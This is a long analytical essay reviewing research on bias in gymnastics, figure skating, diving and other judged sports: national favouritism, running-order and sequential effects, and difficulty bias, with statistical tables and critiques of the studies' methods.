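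The effect lasts long enough to matter at a championship. *Enduring Memory-Influenced Biases in Gymnastic Judging* (1996) reports the same order of accuracy whether judges took the second test immediately, a day later or a week later.

This kind of memory can lower a gymnast's score as well as raise it. If she makes a mistake in the warm-up and corrects it in competition, a judge may still see the mistake. A gymnast who nearly always performs well would usually benefit, even from judges who don't want to favour her. But these experiments concern memories of particular moves, so they don't show how much a reputation built over several years affects scores.

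### Why the marks of famous athletes prove little

At the 2004 Athens Olympics, a gymnast received a high score despite making many errors, and the television analyst Elfi Schlegel said, "I know she has the reputation but that's not right" (Tran, 2004, *Why Gymnastics Judges Will Never Get a Perfect "10"*). Remarks like this are common, but they are hard to turn into evidence of bias, because athletes become famous by performing well and would receive higher marks than others even from perfectly fair judges.

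Comparisons between sports have a similar problem. Salomon and Waguespack, whose work NYU Stern summarises, rated sports by how much results depend on officials' opinions, from not at all in track and field to almost entirely in figure skating. They found that countries that persistently dominated a sport benefited from more subjective scoring, which they attribute to reputation. But sports with subjective scoring also differ from track and field in other ways. For example, they may depend more on a few expert coaches, who could keep one country ahead for decades.

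In *Are judges influenced by past outcomes?*, Courty uses a better method for competition data, a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and just below a cutoff. Figure skaters perform two programmes, and the starting order for the second depends on the results of the first, so judges can tell from the order roughly, or sometimes exactly, how well a skater did earlier. Two skaters with almost identical first scores should be about equally good, but if one narrowly makes a higher starting group, the judges receive a more favourable signal about that skater.

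Courty found that judges systematically rely on the earlier scores, despite explicit instructions not to, and that this biases the rankings. The design largely rules out the explanation that better skaters earned their better marks. It separates the judges' expectations less well from other effects of the starting group, such as a later start or greater confidence.

### How researchers measure national bias

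National bias is easier to study at real competitions because judges from several countries mark the same performance. If the Italian judge gives an Italian gymnast 9.2 and the panel's median is 9.0, the quality of the routine cannot explain the difference.

Part of the 0.2 difference may not be national bias. If this judge also marks foreign gymnasts 0.1 above the median on average, half of the difference is general generosity, and the estimated national bias is 0.1. One performance is far too little evidence, so researchers repeat the comparison over hundreds of marks.

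Heiniger and Mercier (2018), in *National Bias of International Gymnastics Judges during the 2013–2016 Olympic Cycle*, put these pieces into one model:

$$s = c + \left(\mu_j + \beta_{\text{own}} I_{\text{own}} + \beta_{\text{rival}} I_{\text{rival}}\right)\hat{\sigma}_d(c) + \varepsilon$$

The judge's mark *s* starts from the control score *c*, which is again the panel's median. $\mu_j$ is the judge's general harshness or generosity. $I_{\text{own}}$ equals 1 if the gymnast comes from the judge's country and 0 otherwise. $I_{\text{rival}}$ equals 1 if the gymnast finished immediately ahead of or behind a compatriot of the judge. The two β values measure how much the judge favours compatriots and penalises their rivals, and ε is random error.

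The model multiplies everything in the brackets by $\hat{\sigma}_d(c)$, the spread of judging errors that Heiniger and Mercier expect for a routine of that quality. A $\beta_{\text{own}}$ of 0.5 therefore means the average bonus for a compatriot is half the size of an ordinary judging error. They chose this unit because a bonus of 0.2 makes little difference to a gymnast who deserves 5.7 but could change the medals for one who deserves 9.7.

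### How large the bias is in gymnastics

The table shows the estimated bonus judges give compatriots, as a multiple of ordinary judging error. "Finalists" are the top eight gymnasts in the final stage of a competition.

| Discipline | Marks for compatriots | Bonus, all gymnasts | Bonus, finalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men's artistic | 909 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| Women's artistic | 522 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| Rhythmic | 405 | 0.34 | 0.30 (not significant) |
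| Aerobic | 200 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Acrobatic | 257 | 0.04 (not significant) | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Trampoline | 343 | −0.05 (not significant) | 0.02 (not significant) |

In men's artistic gymnastics, the expected spread for a routine worth 9.0 is 0.15 points, so the average bonus is 0.43 × 0.15, or about 0.06 points. Heiniger and Mercier estimate that the bonus for finalists is between 0.06 and 0.15 points depending on the apparatus, or about a tenth of the total deductions.

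They conclude from the larger values for finalists that judges "bend the rules further when it counts". The bonus for finalists is larger only relative to ordinary judging error. In points, their figures give an average bonus of about 0.10 for a routine worth 8.0, compared with 0.06 for a finalist's routine worth 9.5. The relative increase is also uncertain. If the two columns came from separate samples, it would be about twice its standard error in men's and women's artistic gymnastics, and only one and a half times in aerobic gymnastics.

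Judges did not noticeably mark down their compatriots' rivals. The estimated penalty was not statistically significant in any discipline. In a later analysis, the same researchers found a significant penalty in women's artistic and rhythmic gymnastics, but it was only 5 to 7% of the spread between judges.

National bias varied widely between judges. Some gave compatriots a bonus two or three times the size of an ordinary judging error, and for most of these judges a result like that had less than a 1% probability of occurring by chance. Because Heiniger and Mercier tested many judges, a few could have fallen below that threshold by chance, especially those with only one or two marks for compatriots. Differences between countries are also hard to interpret. In men's artistic gymnastics, South Korean judges had an average bias of 0.71 and Dutch judges −0.12, but a few unusual judges account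 for part of the gap, and both countries had good and bad judges.

FIG avoids most of the problem in apparatus finals by choosing judges from other countries. Only 4 of the 740 performances had a mark from a compatriot. This is harder to arrange in all-around finals, where gymnasts compete on every apparatus, and 330 of 1,990 performances had a compatriot's mark. When Heiniger and Mercier removed those marks and recalculated the scores, the ranking changed in 42% of the all-around finals, but only one podium changed. Some of these changes would have happened without bias, since removing a neutral judge's mark can also reverse the order of two gymnasts who are almost tied.

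### Skating, ski jumping and other sports

National bias also occurs in sports other than gymnastics. *National bias in international sports judging* (Braeunig, 2025) reviews 68 publications, including 34 empirical studies of whether judges favour athletes from their own country. Researchers reported evidence of this bias in 28 of the 34, though sometimes only from descriptive statistics.

Half of the 34 studies did not account for how generous each judge was in general. Braeunig gives most weight to 12 that did and that also used regression models to control for other influences. These studies found significant bias in figure skating, ski jumping, diving, dressage and three gymnastics disciplines. Where the results are comparable, the bonus ranges from 13% to 50% of the standard deviation of the judges' marks for the same performance. The 43% in men's artistic gymnastics is towards the upper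 end.

Figure skating judges still tend to favour skaters from their own country. Akabas, writing for Sportico, found that 30 of 36 judges in the short programmes at the 2026 Winter Olympics scored their compatriots more favourably. If each judge had been equally likely to lean either way, a result at least this lopsided would occur about once in 29,000 times. A judge's score for a compatriot was on average 1.93 points higher in the short programme and 3.34 points higher in the long one. In the free dance, 14 of the 15 teams got an above-average score from their own country's judge.

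The economist Eric Zitzewitz studied whether judges react to a biased colleague on their panel. According to Heiniger and Mercier's summary, skating judges reinforced each other's national bias by trading votes, while ski jumping judges offset a colleague's bias. Mother Jones' *Figure Skating Is Hopelessly Corrupt* (2014) compares the ski jumping judge to someone who resists a colleague's unfair hiring decision, and the skating judge to someone who goes along with it and expects a favour in return.

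These reactions distort measurements of national bias. If other skating judges also raise their marks for a judge's compatriot, the panel's median rises, and the difference between that judge's mark and the median understates the bias. If ski jumping judges lower their marks to compensate, the difference overstates it.

For skating, Zitzewitz therefore estimated a "compatriot-judge effect" that combines the judge's own favouritism with any votes gained by trading. The data covered 16 competitions from 2000 to 2002 and 23 from 2002 to 2004, according to Science News' *Figure skating judges get a 10 for duplicity*. Zitzewitz's *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?* reports that the effect increased slightly after skating made judges' marks anonymous. There is much less evidence for vote trading than for ordinary national bias, since Braeunig's review found only one empirical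 study of vote trading.

### Favouritism or shared taste?

Comparing a judge with the rest of the panel rules out better performances by compatriots as the explanation, and adjusting for the judge's average mark rules out the judge being generous to everyone. But the remaining difference does not show the judge's motive, and the method cannot detect a bias the whole panel shares, such as a bonus every judge gives a world champion.

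The main innocent explanation for judges favouring compatriots is shared taste. Judges and athletes from one country often learn the same style, so a judge may honestly prefer a compatriot's performance. Ben Wright, a judge and referee at six Olympics, gave this explanation after a disputed pairs result between Canadian and Russian skaters. "Judges differ because of the backgrounds," he told The Christian Science Monitor in *The cultural vagaries behind ice-judging 'madness'*. He added that culture influences the artistic side and that the differences are very slight.

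In *Patriotic bias in sports judging*, Braeunig (2025) cites two findings that support this explanation. During the Cold War, the marks of East and West German skating judges were correlated, even though their governments were on opposite sides. In regional and national competitions, where nationality could not be the reason, judges favoured skaters from their own local clubs. But loyalty to a club would produce this second result just as a taste for its style would.

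A judge might also favour compatriots only when unsure. Braeunig cites a suggestion by Campbell and Galbraith that skating judges who hesitate between two marks choose the higher one for a compatriot, which would raise those marks by half a scoring step on average. In gymnastics, where the step is 0.1, the same habit would add 0.05 points, nearly all of the average bonus for a men's routine worth 9.0. This habit cannot explain the judges whose bonus is two or three times an ordinary error, or 0.30 to 0.45 points on such a routine.

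National bias does not seem to be largest where judges assess artistry, as it should be if artistic taste were the main cause. Heiniger and Mercier found the most bias in men's artistic gymnastics, which has no separate artistry judges, and none in acrobatic gymnastics, which does. Judges could still have national preferences about technique. The two studies in Braeunig's review that properly compared subjective and objective parts of the score found no significant difference in bias.

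Evidence that judges respond to the stakes would point more clearly to intent, because a judge's taste should not change when a medal is at risk. Some researchers found more bias in finals or among top athletes, but Braeunig lists seven studies with no evidence that higher stakes increase it. The most suggestive evidence comes from surfing, where two or more athletes compete against each other in a heat. Sampaio found that judges marked down a compatriot's opponents when the compatriot was in danger of losing, and did so less when the compatriot was already winning. Shared taste would not produce that pattern, but Sampaio did not control for how generously each judge scores in general.

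Braeunig tested whether national background contributes to judges' national bias by comparing two sports at the 2022 Winter Olympics. Figure skaters and their judges usually rise through clubs and national associations, while snowboarders and their judges belong to a more international community. The data included 22,698 marks from 46 skating judges and 2,466 from eight snowboarding judges. As expected if background matters, Braeunig found significantly more national bias in skating and a negligible amount in snowboarding.

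Part of this contrast may arise because Braeunig divided the marks by their standard deviation to put the sports on a common scale. Snowboarding marks run from 0 to 100 and had a standard deviation of 28, so a two-point bonus, enough to decide a close final, would count as only 0.07 standard deviations. Skating's programme component marks had a standard deviation of 0.93, so a bonus of one 0.25-point step would count as 0.27. With only eight snowboarding judges, a small but important bias would also be hard to detect. The two sports also differ in how judges mark and what they assess, so the comparison cannot show that national background alone explains the contrast.

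## Does the order of performances change the score?

Researchers have looked for two ways the running order might change athletes' marks in judged sports. In an overall order effect, marks rise or fall with position, even for equally good routines. In a sequential effect, each mark depends partly on the performance just before it. The best evidence comes from gymnastics finals, where officials draw the order by lot. Women who perform last in these finals may gain around a tenth of a point over those who perform first. Men seem to gain little or nothing, and the previous gymnast's score makes no measurable difference.

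### Why marks might rise during a competition

Coaches have long believed that performing late is an advantage. Don Peters, a head coach at the 1984 Olympics, says in Tran's article that "the best possible place [in a lineup] is last." He explains that the first gymnast struggles to get a high score because judges need to hold back points for gymnasts who may do better.

In *Revisiting difficulty bias, and other forms of bias, in elite level gymnastics*, the economist Rotthoff (2020) argues that it is sensible for a judge to hold back the highest marks early in a competition. If eight gymnasts perform in random order, the first has only a one in eight chance of being the best. A judge who gives her 9.9 has almost no room to reward a better routine, because the execution score cannot exceed 10. The judge has less reason to hold back as fewer gymnasts remain.

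The ceiling was probably a bigger problem in Peters's day, when gymnasts could still score a perfect 10, than it is now. In the women's finals from 2013 to 2016, execution scores averaged 8.15 on beam and 8.87 on vault, according to Joustra and colleagues. A judge who gives an average mark still has more than a point left for a better routine.

*Serial-Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments* (Unkelbach and Memmert, 2014) proposes a related explanation that does not depend on marks being close to 10. On this account, judges have to work out at the start of each competition how the scale fits the performances they are seeing, which the paper calls calibration. Until they have calibrated, an extreme mark is risky, because a much better or much worse performance may follow and have to be given the same mark. Judges therefore stay near the middle at first, marking good performances too low and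 bad ones too high. In a final, where nearly everybody is good, the average mark should rise as the competition goes on.

### Skaters and gymnasts who perform late

In *Save the last dance for me* (2005), Bruine de Bruin found that marks rose steadily with position in the running order at the World and European figure skating championships and in the Eurovision Song Contest. Later Eurovision songs did better whether juries scored each song immediately or waited until the end. Bruine de Bruin suggests that judges form impressions as they go along, even when they don't have to announce a score until later.

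To explain why later performers do better, Bruine de Bruin told BioEd Online, in *Compete last, finish first*, that judges may concentrate on what is new in each performance: "You ask yourself, did the last one have this neat new thing?" Among excellent skaters, anything new is likely to count in the skater's favour.

In a follow-up with more data, Bruine de Bruin found that skaters who drew a late position in the first round got better scores in both rounds. A late draw may help a skater twice, because the leaders after the first round skate last in the second. Slate (2012) describes having the best performers go last as the least fair option.

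The evidence from gymnastics was less consistent. Rotthoff (2015), in *(Not Finding a) Sequential Order Bias in Elite Level Gymnastics*, found that execution scores rose during the 2009 World Championships. The main disadvantage was competing in the first of the day's four sessions. Rotthoff (2020) repeated the analysis with 1,239 scores from the 2013 championships. Later gymnasts again appeared to do better, but the effect disappeared in an analysis that adjusted for routine difficulty.

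Both analyses used qualification rounds. Rotthoff considered the order in these rounds random, but Joustra and colleagues point out that coaches could still choose the order of their gymnasts. If coaches put their best gymnasts last, later performances would score higher even if the judges were fair. Some gymnasts may also hold back in qualification because they are sure to reach the final or are only interested in another apparatus.

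### Finals with a random order

Joustra and colleagues avoided these problems by using only apparatus finals. They collected 862 men's and 572 women's routines from 18 major championships between 2009 and 2017, leaving out evident failures such as a routine that ended in injury. They also checked that the draw had not placed better gymnasts later. The correlation between a gymnast's rank in qualification and place in the running order averaged 0.00.

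The researchers put the execution scores on a common scale by dividing them by the standard deviation for each apparatus and rulebook period. They fitted a straight line relating score to position in the performance order. For women, the score rose by 0.044 standard deviations per position (p = 0.014). For men, it rose by 0.006, which was not significantly different from zero (p = 0.69).

The women gained between 0.01 and 0.03 points per place, depending on the apparatus and period. The expected gap between the first and eighth gymnasts is seven times as large. This table shows that gap for the finals of 2013 to 2016.

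| Women's apparatus | Standard deviation of scores | Gain per place | Gain from first to eighth | 95% confidence interval for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | 0.62 | 0.027 | 0.19 | 0.04–0.34 |
| Uneven bars | 0.61 | 0.027 | 0.19 | 0.04–0.34 |
| Vault | 0.43 | 0.019 | 0.13 | 0.03–0.24 |
| Floor | 0.40 | 0.018 | 0.12 | 0.02–0.22 |

All four gaps are larger than the smallest deduction, 0.1 points. Position explains only about 1% of the variance in women's scores, so a gymnast's own performance matters far more, but position could still decide a medal. When Aly Raisman and Catalina Ponor tied for third on beam at the 2012 Olympics, Ponor had performed second and Raisman last. By the estimate for that period, performing six places later was worth about 0.19 points. Nobody can tell whether Raisman received such a bonus, but because their totals were equal, even a much smaller one would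 have been enough to decide the medal.

Joustra and colleagues suggest that judges may be responsible for the difference between women and men. Women can lose up to one point for artistry on beam and two on floor, while men's routines have no such deductions, so judges have more discretion when scoring women. But the difference itself is uncertain. The two estimates differ by 0.038 standard deviations per place in the order, with a standard error of about 0.023, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The men's result is also compatible with a modest effect, such as a gain of up to 0.17 points on the high bar between performing first and performing eighth.

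### Later evidence from gymnastics

The women's result has not held up well in newer data. Helder's (2023) bachelor's thesis, *Imperfections in a sport striving for perfection*, analysed 1,684 women's routines from finals between 2018 and 2023, in which gymnasts again competed in random order. Helder subtracted each gymnast's qualification score from her score in the final to account for differences in ability, and found no significant overall order effect. On average, the last gymnast did only 0.03 points better than the first.

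Helder compared each position with the first instead of fitting a line. A line through the eight averages rises by about 0.003 points per place, with a margin of error of about 0.013 either way. This is consistent with either no effect or the lower end of Joustra and colleagues' range. Averaging the two studies, weighted by precision, gives a rise of roughly 0.01 points per place, or 0.07 from first to eighth, with a margin of error that just includes zero.

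Helder's results do not support the artistry explanation either. If artistry were the cause, late gymnasts should gain most on beam and floor. The last gymnast's advantage over the first was 0.02 on beam and 0.09 on floor, and neither was statistically significant. Comparisons within one apparatus are imprecise, though. The samples also differ, since more than two thirds of Helder's routines came from World Cup and World Challenge Cup events, whereas Joustra and colleagues used only major championships.

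*Start order and medal outcomes* (Chen, Chen and Lu, 2026) examined 580 appearances by men in the finals of three Olympic Games and nine World Championships from 2013 to 2024. It found no significant correlation between starting position and final rank on any of the six apparatus, and starting position did not predict who won a medal. Five of the 12 competitions are also in Joustra and colleagues' data, so the evidence is only partly new.

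Chen and colleagues found one exception when they compared the first half of each final with the second. On pommel horse, gymnasts in the second half had higher execution scores (8.41 against 8.07) and won 23 of the 36 medals. They attribute this to steadier routines on an apparatus where a small mistake can cause a fall. But chance is the simplest explanation, because they report 54 statistical tests, of which two or three would be expected to reach significance by chance, and only the two pommel horse results did.

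The evidence makes it plausible, but doesn't prove, that women who perform late have a small advantage. An advantage large enough to matter regularly in men's finals is unlikely. The figure skating result is more consistent, since Bruine de Bruin found it twice, but it may not apply to gymnastics because skating judges mark presentation as well as technique.

### Does the previous performance matter?

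Psychologists distinguish two kinds of sequential effect. Assimilation pulls a mark towards the previous one, so it helps to follow a good performance, while contrast pushes it away, so it helps to follow a bad one. Damisch, Mußweiler and Plessner (2006), in *Olympic medals as fruits of comparison*, proposed that which one occurs depends on whether the two athletes seem similar. In their account, a judge who starts by noticing similarities finds more of them and gives similar marks, while starting with differences leads the judge to find more differences and give marks further apart.

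In their experiments, Damisch and colleagues made athletes seem more or less alike, for example by changing their apparent nationalities, and produced both assimilation and contrast. They found only assimilation in the 2004 Olympic results. Slate reports that the previous gymnast could alter a score by up to two tenths of a point.

The Olympic data are hard to interpret because the order was not random, as Damisch and colleagues acknowledged. Suppose eight gymnasts who deserve 8.0, 8.2, 8.4 and so on up to 9.4 perform in that order, and the judges mark all of them correctly. Every high mark follows another fairly high mark, and the correlation between neighbouring marks is a perfect 1. This would look like extreme assimilation even though no judge had made a mistake.

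Rotthoff found no influence of the previous gymnast in the 2009 or 2013 data, and Joustra and colleagues found none in their randomised finals. Their estimate for women was slightly negative. At the upper end of its confidence interval, following a gymnast two standard deviations better than average would add about 0.08 points on beam, well short of two tenths. Helder found no effect in the later women's finals. Elite gymnastics is therefore unlikely to have a sequential effect of any importance, although the experiments suggest that judges can be susceptible to one.

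*Sequential effects in Olympic synchronized diving scores* (Kramer, 2017) did report an effect, in the opposite direction from the one at the 2004 Olympics. The study analysed 3,872 marks from the 2012 and 2016 Games. In each event, eight pairs of divers performed five or six rounds in front of 11 judges. A computer drew the order for the first round, and the pairs kept it for the rest.

Kramer first compared every mark with the same judge's previous mark and found positive correlations of 0.04 to 0.29, which suggested assimilation. But divers attempt harder dives in later rounds and get lower marks for them, so high marks followed high marks early in the event and low marks followed low marks towards the end. When Kramer analysed each round separately, the correlation was between −0.19 and −0.36 in six of the eight events and zero in the other two. Kramer concluded that judges showed a contrast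 effect, perhaps because judging synchronisation makes them look for differences.

Some of this negative correlation would occur even with perfectly fair judges. No pair can follow itself, so the pair after the best one is always one of the seven weaker pairs, and the pair after the worst is always one of the seven stronger. For a random order of eight pairs, this alone produces an average correlation of about −1/7, or −0.14. The average in Kramer's eight events was −0.21, so only about a third of it needs another explanation. (Joustra and colleagues pooled many finals, which makes this problem negligible.)

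Luck in the draw could explain the rest. If a weak pair happens to dive right after a strong one, it does so in every round, and all 11 judges see it. Kramer's 55 or 66 correlations per event therefore depend on a single draw, and there were only eight draws. A contrast effect in diving is possible, but the evidence for it is weak.

### Judges or athletes?

A random order ensures that late athletes are no more skilled than early ones on average, but they may still perform differently once the competition starts. The last gymnast knows the score she has to beat, which may help her. Joustra and colleagues suggest that women may benefit from this information, while the pressure cancels out the benefit for men. According to Discover's *And the Last Shall Be First*, Bruine de Bruin also accepts that people may simply perform better when they follow others.

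Joustra and colleagues found that difficulty scores did not change with position, so gymnasts who competed later were not systematically attempting harder or easier routines. They could still have performed the same routines more carefully.

Waiting may make late gymnasts perform worse. Before a rule change in 2021, finalists could not warm up on the competition apparatus just before a final, so the last gymnast had gone longest without practice. Under the new rule, the first four warm up and compete, and then the other four do the same. If waiting made late gymnasts worse while judges became more generous, the two effects could cancel out and the scores would show no effect of order. Only three of the competitions in Chen and colleagues' study used the new rule. In Helder's finals under the new rule, the gymnasts who went second, third and seventh did significantly better than those who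 went first, so the results do not show a steady rise from first to last.

Researchers have to keep the performance the same to isolate the judges' effect on the score. The old experiments that moved a gymnast within a team's line-up did this, but their judges expected the best gymnasts to come last. Unkelbach and Memmert describe a cleaner experiment in which judges rated one gymnastics routine as bad, average or good. Half the judges expected to rate only that routine, and 57% of them called it bad or good. The other half expected it to be the first of eight, and only 25% of them called it bad or good. Neither group had seen another routine, so the difference must come from what they expected to judge next.

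Experienced examiners and students showed the same caution when they graded videos of oral exams. Good exams never received an A in first position, but 11.5% did in fifth. Poor exams received an F 22.4% of the time in first position and 30.6% in fifth. So people probably avoid extreme grades at the start of a series. It is less clear how far this applies to elite gymnastics, because an execution judge adds up specified deductions rather than simply choosing between "average" and "good".

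Experts sometimes favour the first performance over later ones. Reimão, Sabbadini and Rego (2025), in *Serial Position Bias Among Experts*, studied the technical challenge in *The Great British Bake Off*, in which the judges taste the dishes without knowing who made them. The bakers have finished by then and can't respond to the tasting order, but the judges still favoured the first dish they tasted.

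If judges are cautious early on because they don't know what is coming, showing them the range of performances first should make them less cautious. Fasold, Memmert and Unkelbach (2015), in *A theory-based intervention to prevent calibration effects in serial sport performance evaluations*, tested this with more than 50 handball coaches, who graded 20 videos of children doing either a dribbling course or a short floor exercise. Each coach saw the videos in a different random order. Coaches who saw no examples beforehand gave the best or worst possible grade 7 times in the first half of the series and 17 times in the second, a difference that would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Coaches who had first watched two of the best and two of the worst performances from an earlier test gave such grades 26 times in the first half and 23 times in the second.

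## Can judges score execution without being swayed by difficulty?

Difficulty bias means giving a routine a higher execution score because it was more difficult. This is much harder to measure than the effect of a randomly drawn running order, because gymnasts choose how difficult their routines are. At the 2013 World Championships, women with harder routines tended to get higher execution scores, even after adjusting for each gymnast's general ability, but men with harder routines did not. Biased judging may explain the women's result, but fair judges could have given the same scores, and nobody seems to have published an experiment that would distinguish the two explanations.

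### Why gymnastics separated the two scores

Before 2006, a gymnast whose routine was hard enough and contained all the required elements started from the maximum score of 10, and judges deducted for errors. By then many of the best gymnasts were starting from 10. Leskošek, Čuk and Bučar Pajek, in *Trends in E and D Scores and Their Influence on Final Results*, examined the 2005 men's European Championships. In the finals on apparatus other than vault, 22 of the 40 routines started from 10. On rings, all but one of the finalists did, so difficulty could hardly affect the result.

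After a judging controversy at the 2004 Olympics, FIG removed the ceiling on difficulty and had separate panels score difficulty and execution. Rohleder, Pizzera and colleagues (2023) write in *Performance rating in men's world elite artistic gymnastics* that the 2006 rules were meant to reduce the dominance of difficulty and differentiate performances more clearly.

Separate panels stop one judge from deciding both scores, but the execution judges can still see how difficult a routine is. Rotthoff notes in *Revisiting difficulty bias, and other forms of bias, in elite level gymnastics* that most judges have already seen an elite gymnast's routine at earlier competitions, or at least in the warm-up. Judges may also have more discretion over hard routines. Callahan, Mulholland and Rotthoff (2016) suggest in *Cultural Bias* that the hardest routines often contain new or rare elements, which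 have no well-defined standard of good execution.

### Two world championships

The separate scores made it possible to test whether execution marks depend on difficulty. Morgan and Rotthoff (2014) tested this in *The Harder the Task, the Higher the Score* with data from the 2009 World Championships, where coaches had less reason to put their best gymnasts last because there was no team competition. They found that gymnasts who attempted more difficult routines received higher execution scores, though they acknowledged that the effect is hard to isolate.

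Rotthoff repeated the test with 1,239 routines from the 2013 championships. The model was essentially:

$$E = \beta_0 + \beta_1 D + \beta_2 D^2 + \beta_3 O + \beta_4 O^2 + \beta_5 S + \text{apparatus} + \text{country} + \varepsilon$$

*E* is the execution score and *D* the difficulty score, both measured in standard deviations above or below the average for the apparatus. *O* is the gymnast's position in the running order. *S*, a proxy for reputation, equals 1 if the gymnast comes from a "superstar" country, one with a strong medal record on that apparatus. The apparatus and country terms account for differences in average score across apparatus and countries. The squared terms allow for a curved relationship, so an increase in difficulty can matter more for an easy routine than for a hard one.

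Good gymnasts do hard routines and do them well, so higher execution scores on harder routines may reflect skill rather than bias. Rotthoff therefore replaced the country terms with a separate constant for each gymnast, so that the model compares each gymnast's scores only with their own scores on other apparatus. Suppose a woman's difficulty is one standard deviation above average on bars and average on beam. If her execution score, relative to the field, is also higher on bars than on beam, that counts as evidence of difficulty bias.

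| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Gymnasts | 134 | 258 |
| Effect of difficulty, β₁ (standard error) | 0.195 (0.070) | −0.009 (0.068) |
| Effect of difficulty squared, β₂ (standard error) | −0.147 (0.021) | 0.037 (0.036) |

Rotthoff concluded that women's scores show a large difficulty bias and men's show none. A difference this large between the two β₁ values would arise by chance only about 4% of the time.

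For women, the squared term means that the predicted bonus shrinks as difficulty rises and then becomes a penalty. Moving from one standard deviation below average difficulty to the average raises the predicted execution score by 0.34 standard deviations. Moving from the average to one above raises it by only 0.05, and moving from one above to two above lowers it by 0.25. Nearly all of the apparent bonus therefore comes from the difference between easy routines and average ones.

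This matters for Rotthoff's main example, Larisa Iordache, who finished fourth in the women's all-around. Rotthoff calculates that if she had raised her difficulty on bars by one standard deviation (0.89 points), the bonus on her execution score would have lifted her to third. But the women's curve predicts a bonus for that increase only if the difficulty of her original routine was less than 0.16 standard deviations above average, and a medal contender's routine is usually harder than that.

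When Rotthoff estimated the effect separately for women from superstar countries, their execution scores rose steeply with difficulty, while β₁ for the other women fell to 0.118 and was no longer statistically significant. Rotthoff takes this to mean that judges give the best-trained women the biggest bonus. It could equally mean that strong national programmes keep a hard element out of competition until the gymnast can do it cleanly.

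### How fair judges could produce the same scores

Difficulty and execution can be related for several reasons at once. Better athletes attempt harder routines and also make fewer errors, which produces a positive correlation. But hard elements leave more room for error than easy ones, which produces a negative one. If *k* is the increase in execution per unit of difficulty that comes from ability, *f* the loss from extra faults, and *b* the bonus from biased judges, then researchers observe only the sum:

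$$\text{observed slope} = k - f + b$$

An observed slope of 0.2 could come from *k* = 0.5, *f* = 0.3 and no bias, or from *k* = 0.3, *f* = 0.3 and a bias of 0.2. The men's slope of about zero is just as ambiguous, because a bonus from the judges could be cancelling out the extra faults in harder routines.

Comparing each gymnast with herself removes the effect of general ability from *k*, but not the effect of ability on a particular apparatus. A beam specialist will probably choose harder elements on beam than on other apparatus, and also perform them better.

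Failed elements can also make the data misleading, because one mistake can lower both scores. The difficulty judges don't credit a very poorly performed element, while the execution judges deduct for it, as Čuk, Fink and Leskošek explain in *Modeling the Final Score in Artistic Gymnastics by Different Weights of Difficulty*. A gymnast who planned a difficulty of 5.8 and fell on her hardest element might get 5.3 for difficulty and lose more than a point for execution. In the data, she would look like someone who attempted an easy routine and was marked down for it.

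Failures of this kind could explain why the women's curve is steepest among the easiest routines. Rotthoff's 2013 data include a difficulty score 6.36 standard deviations below average and an execution score 9.14 below. Scores that low suggest a routine broke down, and even a few can strongly influence a fitted curve.

A gymnastics fan's blog post, *More Difficulty = Better Execution Score?* (2015), shows how much one routine can matter in a small sample. Among the 24 women in the all-around final of the 2014 World Championships, the correlation between difficulty and execution scores on floor was 0.44. Without Laura Waem's routine, which received 4.4 for difficulty and 6.233 for execution, it was 0.15. On beam, however, the correlation stayed at 0.55 after the blogger removed the most extreme routine. On vault it was negative for both women and men, but not significantly.

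### Judges who watched the same routine

Callahan and colleagues re-examined the 2009 championships with the method used to study national bias, comparing the marks that six judges gave the same routine. They calculated how far each mark was above or below the routine's overall execution score, in relative terms. Then they asked whether difficulty had more influence on judges from countries that had a trade agreement with the gymnast's country, which they treated as a sign of cultural closeness. They left out judges from the gymnast's own country.

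For each extra point of difficulty, judges from trade partners raised the mark slightly more than other judges did, by about 0.25% (p = 0.044). Callahan and colleagues convert this to 0.054 points for a routine one standard deviation harder, and argue that a bias of this size could have changed the medals.

The conversion appears to be wrong. One standard deviation of difficulty was 0.83 points and the average execution score was 7.85, so the effect is 0.00246 × 0.83 × 7.85, or 0.016 points. Dividing by the standard deviation of the relative scores (0.038) produces the published figure, but that figure is in standard deviations, not points. An extra 0.016 points from one judge is about a sixth of the smallest deduction, and averaging over the panel makes it even smaller.

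As with national bias, this method cannot detect a bonus that the whole panel gives. It can only show that some judges respond to difficulty more than others.

### Diving, where the difficulty is fixed in advance

Divers submit a list of their dives before a meet and can't change it afterwards, so judges know which dive they are about to see. Each dive's degree of difficulty comes from a published table and stays the same even if the diver performs it badly. A mistake therefore lowers only the execution score, whereas in gymnastics it can lower the difficulty score too.

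In *Maximizing Diver Score by Examining Discrepancies in Diver Competency and Judges' Marks*, McGee (2023) analysed about 38,000 dives from the one-metre springboard at American high-school meets. McGee estimated each diver's ability by averaging their scores before multiplication by difficulty, then subtracted this average from the score for each dive. Like Rotthoff's comparison across apparatus, this compares each athlete's harder attempts with their easier ones.

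Divers generally scored above their own average on easy dives and below it on hard ones, the opposite of what difficulty bias would produce. The median difference was +1.87 for dives of difficulty 1.5 and −3.04 for dives of 3.0 or more. A typical dive scored about 16, which seems to be the sum of three judges' marks, so the median drop on the hardest dives was about one point per judge.

McGee first describes a negative difference as strict judging, then offers a more convincing explanation. Divers have practised their hardest dives less and sometimes attempt one that is beyond them. In the formula above, this means *f* is large. The hard dives could have deserved even lower marks than they received, so judges might still have been generous to them.

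The official table also doesn't perfectly match what these divers found hard. Dives rated 1.8 scored further below the divers' averages than dives rated 2.3 or 2.6, probably because most dives rated 1.8 or 1.9 involve twists, and twisting dives generally scored poorly.

McGee also cites Bruno's study of the 1983 American indoor championships, which found that judges penalised difficult dives less than expected. Both findings can be true, because a hard dive can lose points and still lose fewer than expected. Whether this counts as bias depends on how many faults a fair judge would have seen, and neither study measured the faults.

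### Technical and component scores in figure skating

In figure skating, the technical score and the component score, for presentation, are very closely related. In *Technical and Program Component scores frozen together*, Cheng and Gonzalez collected results from 208 competitions in the 2018–19 season. Technical scores accounted for at least 88.9% of the variance in component scores in each of the four disciplines, and for 94.4% in ice dance, which has no jumps. Cheng and Gonzalez interpret the relationship as difficulty bias.

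These percentages are much weaker evidence than they look, because the data combine skaters of every level from beginner to elite. An Olympic skater is better than a beginner at both jumping and skating to music. The rules also create some of the difference, since the permitted elements, programme length and number of components that judges mark vary by level.

An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose three equally large groups of skaters average 20, 40 and 60 on both technical and component scores. Within each group, both scores have a standard deviation of 4 and are uncorrelated. In the combined data, the technical score would still predict 89% of the variance in component scores.

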